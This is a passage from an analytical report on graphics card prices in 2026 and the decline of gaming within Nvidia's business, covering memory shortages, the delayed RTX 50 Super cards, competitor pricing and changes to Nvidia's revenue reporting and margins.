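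Scarcity had already raised the price of the RTX 5070 Ti earlier in the year. By February it had risen by about $190 across the ten countries, compared with $70 for the 12GB RTX 5070 and about $50 for AMD's 16GB RX 9070 XT. TechSpot concluded that VRAM costs alone could not explain the increase, and blamed a sharp cut in the card's production. By August the card's price increase per gigabyte was ordinary, because memory costs had caught up with the earlier rise.

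AI buyers probably had their largest effect on the RTX 5090. At $19 a gigabyte, its 32GB of memory would account for about $600 of the $2,900 increase, leaving about $2,300 unexplained. TechSpot attributed the price largely to the card's AI performance and its memory. In July, buyers who needed only the memory could get Nvidia's RTX Pro 4500, a 32GB workstation card, for around $3,100, some $900 less than an RTX 5090. Its GPU was closer to that of an RTX 5080, so people who bought the RTX 5090 were paying for a fast chip as well as for memory. Rich gamers also want a fast chip, so shop prices cannot show how many of the buyers were building AI systems.

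Most of the rise in graphics card prices was common to several countries, so US import tariffs, which would not raise prices in Germany, cannot be its main cause. From November to August, the RTX 5070 rose by 67% in the US and 36% in Germany, and the 16GB RTX 5060 Ti by 83% and 55%, but the RTX 5070 Ti rose by 44% in the US and 48% in Germany. A tariff would not normally affect one card and spare another, so tariffs explain at most part of the extra US increase on some models. Shops' stocks also differed. TechSpot noted in February that prices had risen less in countries that had imported more cards before the increases. In July, Canada had the highest prices relative to launch, with the US and Britain close behind. In October, Japanese prices were up to 41% above those on Amazon's US site, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU prices spike in Japan*.

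The effect of the missing RTX 50 Super cards is the hardest to measure. Without a 24GB model, anyone who needed more than 16GB in a new GeForce card had to compete for the RTX 5090, which must have helped keep its price up. Shops may also have had less reason to discount older cards when no replacement was coming. But the Super cards would have used even more of the scarce memory, and new models do not always lower prices. For example, AMD launched the Radeon RX 9070 GRE in the spring or early summer at $550, the launch price of the RX 9070, although TechSpot found the GRE 17% slower. Because the memory shortage both delayed the Super cards and made existing cards expensive, price data cannot show how much of the increase was due to the delay.

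### AMD, Intel, used cards and consoles

For much of the year, AMD's Radeon cards were the obvious alternative to Nvidia's. The RTX 5070 Ti competes directly with the RX 9070 XT and cost 25% more at launch. Across the ten countries TechSpot covered, the difference was 42% in July and 50% in August. By then, an RTX 5060 with 8GB cost about as much in the US as an RX 9060 XT with 16GB. In July TechSpot had called the RTX 5070 the best option in Nvidia's range, but in August it advised anyone who had to buy a card to choose a Radeon.

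AMD's advantage shrank in the autumn. In October the price of the 16GB RX 9060 XT rose by an average of 17%, and the prices of the RX 9070 and RX 9070 XT by 12% each. Günsch's *Bericht aus China* reported that another increase was due in November, based on a Chinese forum post that cited board partners. It gave more expensive GDDR6 memory as the likely main reason. Timm (2026) wrote in *Wochenrück- und Ausblick* that the RX 9070 XT cost just under €1,000 in Germany at the end of November, up from €730 in August. The RTX 5070 Ti still cost about €400 more. Buyers had little reason to expect help from a new generation of cards before mid-to-late 2027.

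Intel's cards were even cheaper, when shops had them. The Arc B580 has 12GB and cost $310 in the US in August, about the same as an 8GB RTX 5050. But the number of models on sale fell between April and July, and TechSpot often found only one or two offers in a country for the smaller B570, too few to do much to hold down the prices of other cards.

Used card prices rose more slowly than new ones, with two large exceptions. Murtaza (2026) reported in *Used graphics card prices rise 5.7% on eBay* that, over six weeks of tracking up to September, the RTX 5080 and AMD's older RX 7900 XTX had each gone up by 27%. The AMD card has 24GB of VRAM, the capacity planned for the RTX 5080 Super, so some buyers may have wanted the memory that Nvidia had held back. The 16GB RTX 5080 rose just as much, which suggests that demand for fast cards in general also mattered.

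The memory shortage affects consoles too. The price of Sony's PlayStation 5, which contains 16GB of GDDR6, rose by $150 between mid-2025 and August 2026. TechSpot thought the GDDR6 accounted for a decent part of the increase, though the console's flash storage had also become much more expensive. The Steam Machine, Valve's living-room gaming PC, came out shortly before the July survey at what TechSpot called a "terrible price".

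### What cheap 8GB cards mean for game developers

In the first half of 2026, the shortage pushed buyers with limited budgets toward cards with little memory. In January, Tom's Hardware's *GPU price tracking 2026* (2026) found 8GB models near their launch prices, while the RTX 5070 Ti and RTX 5080 were hard to find at a reasonable price. It also mentioned claims that Nvidia was allocating memory based on potential revenue per gigabyte. TechSpot thought its February prices supported reports that Nvidia was prioritizing the RTX 5070 and the 8GB RTX 5060 Ti. By August, the 16GB RTX 5060 Ti cost roughly 50% more than the 8GB version.

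People keep graphics cards for years, so a studio planning a game for 2028 has to expect many players with the 8GB cards of 2025 and 2026. It can make the game fit mainly by shrinking textures. Halving a texture's width and height cuts its memory to a quarter. Suppose a game needs 12GB at its highest settings, 8GB of it for textures:

- highest settings = 8GB of textures + 4GB of other data = 12GB
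- textures halved in width and height = 2GB + 4GB = 6GB

The second version fits on an 8GB card with some room for the operating system and other programs, but surfaces look blurrier up close. The other 4GB is harder to reduce because it includes the shapes in the scene and the data for ray tracing. If that part grows past 8GB, no texture setting will make the game fit. Slow growth in VRAM therefore limits how complex a scene can be, even for owners of cards with more memory, unless the studio builds a separate version for them.

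Some games already need more than 8GB of graphics memory at their highest settings. In PCGamesN's test, *Indiana Jones and the Great Circle* filled the 12GB of an RTX 5070 at 1080p, which implies that an 8GB card would fall at least 4GB short at the same settings. The game may still be playable on 8GB, since players can lower the settings. Tom's Hardware said more mildly that an 8GB card is not well prepared for the future, because games keep needing more memory for textures and shaders, the small programs that calculate how surfaces look.

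### Players' reactions and Nvidia's position

Much of the anger was about expensive cards. In early 2026, when the RTX 5090 cost almost twice its launch price, a columnist blamed AI in TechRadar's *High-end PC gaming is in big trouble, thanks to AI* (2026). In November, TechRadar's *Nvidia GPU price hike rumor* said that a $3,000 RTX 5080 and a $2,000 RTX 5070 Ti could be a "finishing blow for high-end PC gaming". The rumor remained unconfirmed. TechRadar's *Nvidia RTX 5080 Super rumor suggests it's now delayed* linked rising prices to the missing refresh and called the future bleak.

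Readers were more divided. One commenter on TechSpot's *Graphics Card Prices Are Rising Fast (Again)* wrote that "Nvidia spent years training PC gamers to accept $1,000 GPUs", and then $1,500 and $2,000 ones. Another was still happy with a Radeon RX 6800 XT, a card from 2020, and a third advised waiting because earlier price surges had ended. In July, TechSpot itself advised people who badly needed a card to buy soon and everyone else to keep the one they had until a new generation arrived.

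ComputerBase asked its readers which card they would choose if they had to pay for it themselves. By the time of Timm's article, 84.2% of 1,704 voters had picked the RX 9070 XT and 15.8% the RTX 5070 Ti. The voters were registered readers of an enthusiast site, and the poll recorded preferences rather than purchases. The Nvidia card cost €400 more, so the result reflects price more than loyalty to AMD.

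In February, TechSpot came close to accusing Nvidia of no longer wanting to sell gamers powerful cards, writing that the company did not seem interested in offering the RTX 5090 as a viable gaming flagship. It suggested that Nvidia kept the GeForce name on the card so that sales to AI professionals would raise its reported gaming revenue. Nvidia publicly blamed limited supply, said it would love to have more for gaming, and denied that it had discontinued the RTX 5090.

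Prices in the first half of the year give the charge some support, because the powerful cards became scarce and expensive while 8GB models stayed close to their launch prices. But weak demand for 8GB cards would produce a similar pattern, and TechSpot considered the 8GB RTX 5060 Ti a bad product that few people wanted. From August, prices of the cheap cards rose steeply too, which fits a general shortage better than a plan to withdraw only from the high end. Nvidia can want to sell more gaming cards and still allocate memory to other products first, so its statements do not refute the complaint that gamers come second.

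## Gaming's place in Nvidia's business

Gaming brought in just over half of Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2020 and 7.4% in fiscal 2026, the last full year before the pause. Even so, gaming revenue nearly tripled over those six years, reaching a record in fiscal 2026.

### Revenue from fiscal 2016 to fiscal 2026

Our World in Data's *NVIDIA's quarterly revenue by market segment* (2026) divides the company's revenue from fiscal 2016 onward into data centers and everything else. Because "everything else" includes more than gaming, the table uses the gaming figures in Nvidia's filings. Amounts are in billions of dollars, and shares are of total revenue.

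| Fiscal year | Total | Gaming | Gaming share | Data center | Data-center share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 5.0 | 2.8 | 56.2% | 0.3 | 6.8% |
| 2017 | 6.9 | 4.1 | 58.8% | 0.8 | 12.0% |
| 2018 | 9.7 | 5.5 | 56.8% | 1.9 | 19.9% |
| 2019 | 11.7 | 6.2 | 53.3% | 2.9 | 25.0% |
| 2020 | 10.9 | 5.5 | 50.5% | 3.0 | 27.3% |
| 2021 | 16.7 | 7.8 | 46.5% | 6.7 | 40.2% |
| 2022 | 26.9 | 12.5 | 46.3% | 10.6 | 39.4% |
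| 2023 | 27.0 | 9.1 | 33.6% | 15.0 | 55.6% |
| 2024 | 60.9 | 10.4 | 17.1% | 47.5 | 78.0% |
| 2025 | 130.5 | 11.4 | 8.7% | 115.2 | 88.3% |
| 2026 | 215.9 | 16.0 | 7.4% | 193.7 | 89.7% |

Gaming's share of Nvidia's revenue has fallen every year since fiscal 2017, but gaming revenue itself fell only in fiscal 2020 and fiscal 2023. Each decline followed a cryptocurrency mining boom in which miners bought gaming cards in bulk.

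Data-center revenue first exceeded gaming revenue in the quarter that ended on July 26, 2020, at $1.75 billion against $1.65 billion. Nvidia had just bought Mellanox, a maker of data-center networking equipment, which brought in about 14% of the company's revenue that quarter. Without Mellanox, gaming would still have been ahead. Gaming led for the next six quarters. Data center overtook it again in the quarter that ended on May 1, 2022, with $3.75 billion against $3.62 billion, and has been ahead ever since. The first full year in which it led was fiscal 2023, which ended on January 29, 2023.

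The lasting change therefore came roughly six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. At first, weak gaming sales contributed as much to it as AI did. Gaming revenue fell 27% in fiscal 2023, as pandemic demand faded and shops worked through unsold cards, while data-center revenue rose 41%. Total revenue barely changed because the two nearly offset each other.

Nvidia's data-center revenue then grew faster than analysts expected. In the quarter to October 2023, data centers brought in $14.5 billion of Nvidia's $18.1 billion in revenue, almost as much as they had in all of fiscal 2023. At the time, the investment research firm Morningstar projected that data-center revenue would reach $100 billion in fiscal 2028, but Nvidia passed that figure in fiscal 2025.

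Nvidia's gaming revenue reached a record in fiscal 2026, 29% above the previous peak in fiscal 2022. Gaming's share of the company's revenue still fell, because gaming revenue grew by $4.7 billion that year while data center revenue grew by $78.6 billion.

Nvidia's gaming revenue has always included sales to people who weren't gamers. In 2022 Nvidia paid a $5.5 million penalty to settle US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charges that it had not told investors how much cryptocurrency mining contributed to the growth of its gaming revenue in fiscal 2018. AI buyers may also have contributed to gaming revenue growth in fiscal 2026, since some use the RTX 5090, whose sales Nvidia counted as gaming.

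### The move to Edge Computing

Nvidia stopped publishing gaming revenue in May 2026, when it reported results for the quarter that ended on April 26. Until then, it divided its sales into data center, gaming, professional visualization, automotive, and a small category for computer makers and other customers. It merged the last four into a category called Edge Computing. Our World in Data compared eight quarters that Nvidia has reported both ways and found that Edge Computing equals the sum of the four older categories.

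In the same change, Nvidia split its data-center revenue into "Hyperscale", for the largest cloud and internet companies, and "AI Clouds, Industrial & Enterprise", for other customers. It probably did so because investors wanted to know who was buying its data-center products, which made up more than 90% of revenue but had been reported as a single line. In the quarter to October 2026, Hyperscale revenue was $60 billion and the other data-center line was $47 billion, according to East Money's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026), a Chinese summary and translation of Nvidia's November call with analysts. Each was far larger than Nvidia's combined revenue outside the data center.

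That explains why Nvidia added detail on data center better than why it stopped reporting gaming separately, since it could have split data center in two and kept the gaming figure. Gaming's small share of revenue is a poor reason for dropping the figure, because Nvidia had for years published even smaller ones for automotive and professional visualization. The timing also invites suspicion, because Nvidia dropped the figure in its first results after warning in February that short supply would hold back gaming. Nothing shows that Nvidia meant to hide how much gaming was held back, but the change had that effect.

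Edge Computing brought in $6.4 billion of Nvidia's $81.6 billion in revenue in the April quarter, or 7.8%. Some outlets misread this percentage as GeForce's share of Edge Computing, which is unknown. In the previous quarter, the last with separate figures, gaming made up 64% of the combined revenue of the businesses that Nvidia later merged into Edge Computing.

Outsiders can calculate Edge Computing revenue for earlier periods by adding up the old reporting lines, but they can't separate gaming revenue from the new totals. Nvidia's accounts therefore no longer show whether gaming revenue rose or fell in 2026, whether it recovered for the holidays, or how well a new GeForce generation sells.

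Revenue from Nvidia's Graphics segment is a second, rougher indication of GeForce sales, because the segment also includes workstation and some data-center products. In the quarter to July 2026 its revenue was $7.9 billion, up 46% from a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion*. That is an increase of about $2.5 billion, while Edge Computing grew by 27%, or about $1.6 billion, over the same period. Unless automotive sales shrank, at least $0.9 billion of the Graphics segment's growth must have come from products sold to data centers, so strong Graphics revenue is not evidence of strong GeForce sales.

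Nvidia published this figure later than usual in the autumn. It normally reports its segments in a quarterly SEC filing on the day of its results, but in November it said the filing would follow in "the coming weeks", according to *Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets* (Oreskovic, 2026).

### Fiscal 2027 and the February warning

The table shows the last seven quarters in billions of dollars, with the old lines added together to give Edge Computing for fiscal 2026.

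| Quarter ended | Total | Data center | Edge Computing | Edge Computing share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 27, 2025 | 44.1 | 39.1 | 5.0 | 11.2% |
| July 27, 2025 | 46.7 | 41.1 | 5.6 | 12.1% |
| October 26, 2025 | 57.0 | 51.2 | 5.8 | 10.2% |
| January 25, 2026 | 68.1 | 62.3 | 5.8 | 8.5% |
| April 26, 2026 | 81.6 | 75.2 | 6.4 | 7.8% |
| July 26, 2026 | 96.2 | 89.0 | 7.2 | 7.5% |
| October 25, 2026 | 115.8 | 107.6 | 8.2 | 7.1% |

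Nvidia's revenue outside data centers was $8.2 billion in the October quarter, about 42% more than a year earlier. Blackwood (2026) calculated this figure in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* by subtracting data-center revenue from the total. The whole company's revenue grew by almost $19.6 billion between the July and October quarters, more than gaming brought in during its record year.

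At first sight, 42% growth is hard to square with a warning that short supply would hurt gaming. But the growth need not have come from gaming. Suppose automotive and the small category for computer makers stayed at their January 2026 level of about $0.8 billion, which leaves roughly $7.5 billion for gaming and professional visualization in the October quarter:

| Assumption | Gaming | Professional visualization |
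|---|---|---|
| Professional visualization unchanged since January | $6.2 billion, up 44% on the year | $1.3 billion |
| Gaming unchanged from a year earlier | $4.3 billion | $3.2 billion, about four times as much |
| Gaming down by a fifth from a year earlier | $3.4 billion | $4.1 billion, more than five times as much |

None of these can be ruled out. Professional visualization revenue in the quarter to January 2026 was already 2.6 times its level a year earlier, and Nvidia credited workstations for Edge Computing's growth in the spring. The first case would mean that gaming revenue far exceeded its previous quarterly record. That is unlikely because cards were so scarce, though much higher prices could have produced more revenue from fewer cards. New products such as the RTX Spark processor for PCs make the calculation harder still.

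Nvidia's own remarks are more useful, but it made fewer of them as the year went on. In May it said that high memory and system prices had slowed consumer demand for PCs. In August, Nvidia (2026) listed ten recent highlights for Edge Computing, including RTX Spark, a desktop AI computer, robotaxis and a humanoid robot design. The list did not include GeForce or any game, and the press release did not mention consumer demand. Nvidia did discuss memory prices that month, but as a cost of its AI systems. East Money's list of the main points from the November call includes Edge Computing among the fast-growing businesses but does not mention gaming.

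According to the May remark, memory held back the consumer business, as Nvidia had warned in February. But in February Kress had described demand as strong and supply as the limit, and by May high prices were also putting buyers off. Scarce memory both limits the number of cards Nvidia can supply and raises the price of the rest of the PC, so some people who would have bought a card no longer build a computer to put it in.

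Kress's estimate of "a couple quarters" was too short. That period would have ended in July, but in October Nvidia still described supplies of its top gaming cards as constrained. Nvidia never estimated how much revenue the shortage cost its gaming business, and the amount can no longer be worked out from its results.

*What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that Huang's resignation as chief executive was announced by Nvidia on November 12, and that Kress became interim chief executive. The board chair attributed the resignation to personal behavior inconsistent with the company's code of conduct, according to Kerravala. In Nvidia's results five days later, Kress said that "our roadmap is on track". The products that Kerravala lists from that roadmap, Vera Rubin Ultra in 2027 and Feynman in 2028, are for data centers. The change of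 leadership cannot explain the pause, since Nvidia's managers had reportedly delayed the RTX 50 refresh eleven months earlier.

### Why Nvidia expects a lower gross margin

Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall from 74.8% in the October quarter to between 71% and 72% in the next one. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026), which reproduces the company's press release, also gives a revenue forecast of $130 billion, plus or minus 3%. At the middle of both ranges:

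- production costs in the October quarter = 25.2% of $115.8 billion = about $29 billion
- production costs in the next quarter = 28.5% of $130 billion = about $37 billion

Costs would rise by 27% and revenue by 12%. Part of that revenue growth would come from the next quarter's extra week. Per week, revenue would rise by about 4%, from $8.9 billion to $9.3 billion.

Memory is the main cause Nvidia has named, and in August Kress had already forecast the fall. Tom's Hardware reported that month that Nvidia had committed to buy up to $160 billion of memory, including under a supply pact with SK Hynix. That sum equals the quarter's increase in all of Nvidia's supply commitments, so some of it may be for things other than memory. Blackwood points to further pressure from Nvidia's sale of complete racks, which combine its processors with memory, networking and other parts that have different costs.

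On Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), in November 2025, Kress warned that input costs were rising but said Nvidia was working to keep its gross margin in the mid-seventies during fiscal 2027. It did so for the first three quarters. If the fourth quarter matches the forecast, the full-year margin will be about 74%.

Gaming can explain little of the fall in Nvidia's gross margin. Edge Computing is about 7% of revenue, so even a ten-point drop in its gross margin would lower the company's by only 0.7 points. The RTX 50 Super cards would also have been too small a part of revenue to make much difference, which weakens the idea that Nvidia delayed them in December 2025 to keep its promise about margins.

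Nvidia expects its margin to reach its lowest point next quarter and recover slightly in fiscal 2028. Shilov reports that rising costs made Nvidia revise its pricing strategy for that year. In other words, Nvidia is shipping expensive AI systems now, accepting a lower margin for a quarter, and raising prices afterward. If the reports about the RTX 50 Super are right, Nvidia responded to the same cost problem in gaming by not shipping the card.

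### Turning point, older shift or temporary shortage

In 2026, Nvidia released no new GeForce desktop card, stopped reporting gaming revenue and left GeForce out of its August highlights. All three were firsts, or nearly so, and they came within months of each other. Only the missing card affects what gamers can buy, and Nvidia did not plan that in advance. According to The Information, it had finished designing a refresh and scheduled it for 2026. That is evidence against the view that Nvidia stopped being a gaming company in any important sense that year, because a company giving up on gaming would have had little reason to prepare a refresh.

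Gaming's share of Nvidia's revenue had been falling for nine years, and data centers had been the larger business since 2022. By fiscal 2025 gaming brought in less than a tenth of revenue, so a parts shortage would have cost Nvidia more in data centers than in gaming. This difference did not matter as long as the company could get enough parts for both. Nvidia launched the RTX 40 Super cards in January 2024, at the end of the year in which gaming's share fell fastest, and the RTX 50 series in 2025. The declining share therefore cannot by itself explain why the pause came only in 2026.

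The memory shortage explains the timing of the pause and suggests that the pause is temporary in principle, because GeForce cards will be easier to make when memory is cheaper. It may still last several years. Memory makers expect tight supply through 2028, and Nvidia now has supply agreements that run to the end of the decade, Kerravala writes. Those agreements protect the products Nvidia chooses to put first, and its growth forecasts leave little doubt that these are its AI products. In November it raised its forecast of revenue growth in fiscal 2028 from 70% to about 75%.

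That forecast shows how small gaming could become without shrinking at all. Nvidia's revenue for fiscal 2027 will be about $424 billion if the last quarter meets the forecast:

- fiscal 2028 revenue = $424 billion × 1.75 = about $742 billion
- gaming's share at its record revenue = $16 billion ÷ $742 billion = about 2.2%

The most convincing explanation is that Nvidia's priorities had changed by about 2023, but gamers had no reason to notice until the memory shortage left the company unable to supply everyone. If so, the end of the shortage will bring new cards but will not restore gaming's old position, and GeForce buyers will be vulnerable again the next time Nvidia runs short of a part that its gaming and AI businesses both need. The pause would mark a turning point only if Nvidia kept skipping or delaying gaming products after memory became plentiful, and no one can observe that yet.

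### What GeForce is still worth to Nvidia

Gaming remains a large and profitable business, though it is small by Nvidia's standards. Its $16 billion of revenue in fiscal 2026 exceeded the entire company's revenue in fiscal 2020. Gaming also helps pay for Nvidia's professional cards, which use many of the same GPU designs as GeForce cards. Professional visualization brought in only $3.2 billion in fiscal 2026, so without gaming, Nvidia would have to recover the cost of those designs from a much smaller market.

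GeForce has also been a cheap way for developers to start using Nvidia's software. CUDA, its platform for general computing on GPUs, works on both gaming cards and accelerators, so a student can write a program at home that later runs in a data center. In 2012, three researchers at the University of Toronto used two GeForce GTX 580 cards to train AlexNet, the image-recognition model that set off the modern boom in neural networks. Nvidia still values this market. In its August release, the company described work to make popular open AI models run better on its RTX products and promoted RTX Spark as a PC chip with the full CUDA platform.

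This argument is weaker than it was in 2012, because developers can now rent a data-center GPU by the hour or buy one of Nvidia's small desktop AI computers. High prices also weaken it, because a student can no longer easily start with a card that costs $2,000. But someone who learns on a rented machine can move to another company's chips more easily than someone who owns an Nvidia card, so Nvidia would lose something if cheap GeForce cards disappeared.

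GeForce could also give Nvidia some protection if spending on AI fell, but not enough to make up for a large drop. If data-center revenue fell by half from its October level, Nvidia would lose about $54 billion a quarter, and gaming's best quarter on record brought in $4.3 billion. In fiscal 2023, when the amounts were smaller, data centers made up for a fall in gaming revenue.

Gaming could still give Nvidia a use for some of its supplies in an AI downturn. Memory would probably become cheaper and TSMC would have spare production lines, and gaming cards need both. Nvidia has committed to buy $390 billion of supplies, and though much of this is specific to AI systems, some of the manufacturing capacity could be used to make GeForce chips. To benefit, Nvidia would need current designs, board partners that had stayed in the business and players who still wanted its cards. Keeping these through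 a long shortage costs little compared with what Nvidia spends on AI, which is a good commercial reason to expect more GeForce generations, even if the cards arrive later and in smaller numbers than players would like.
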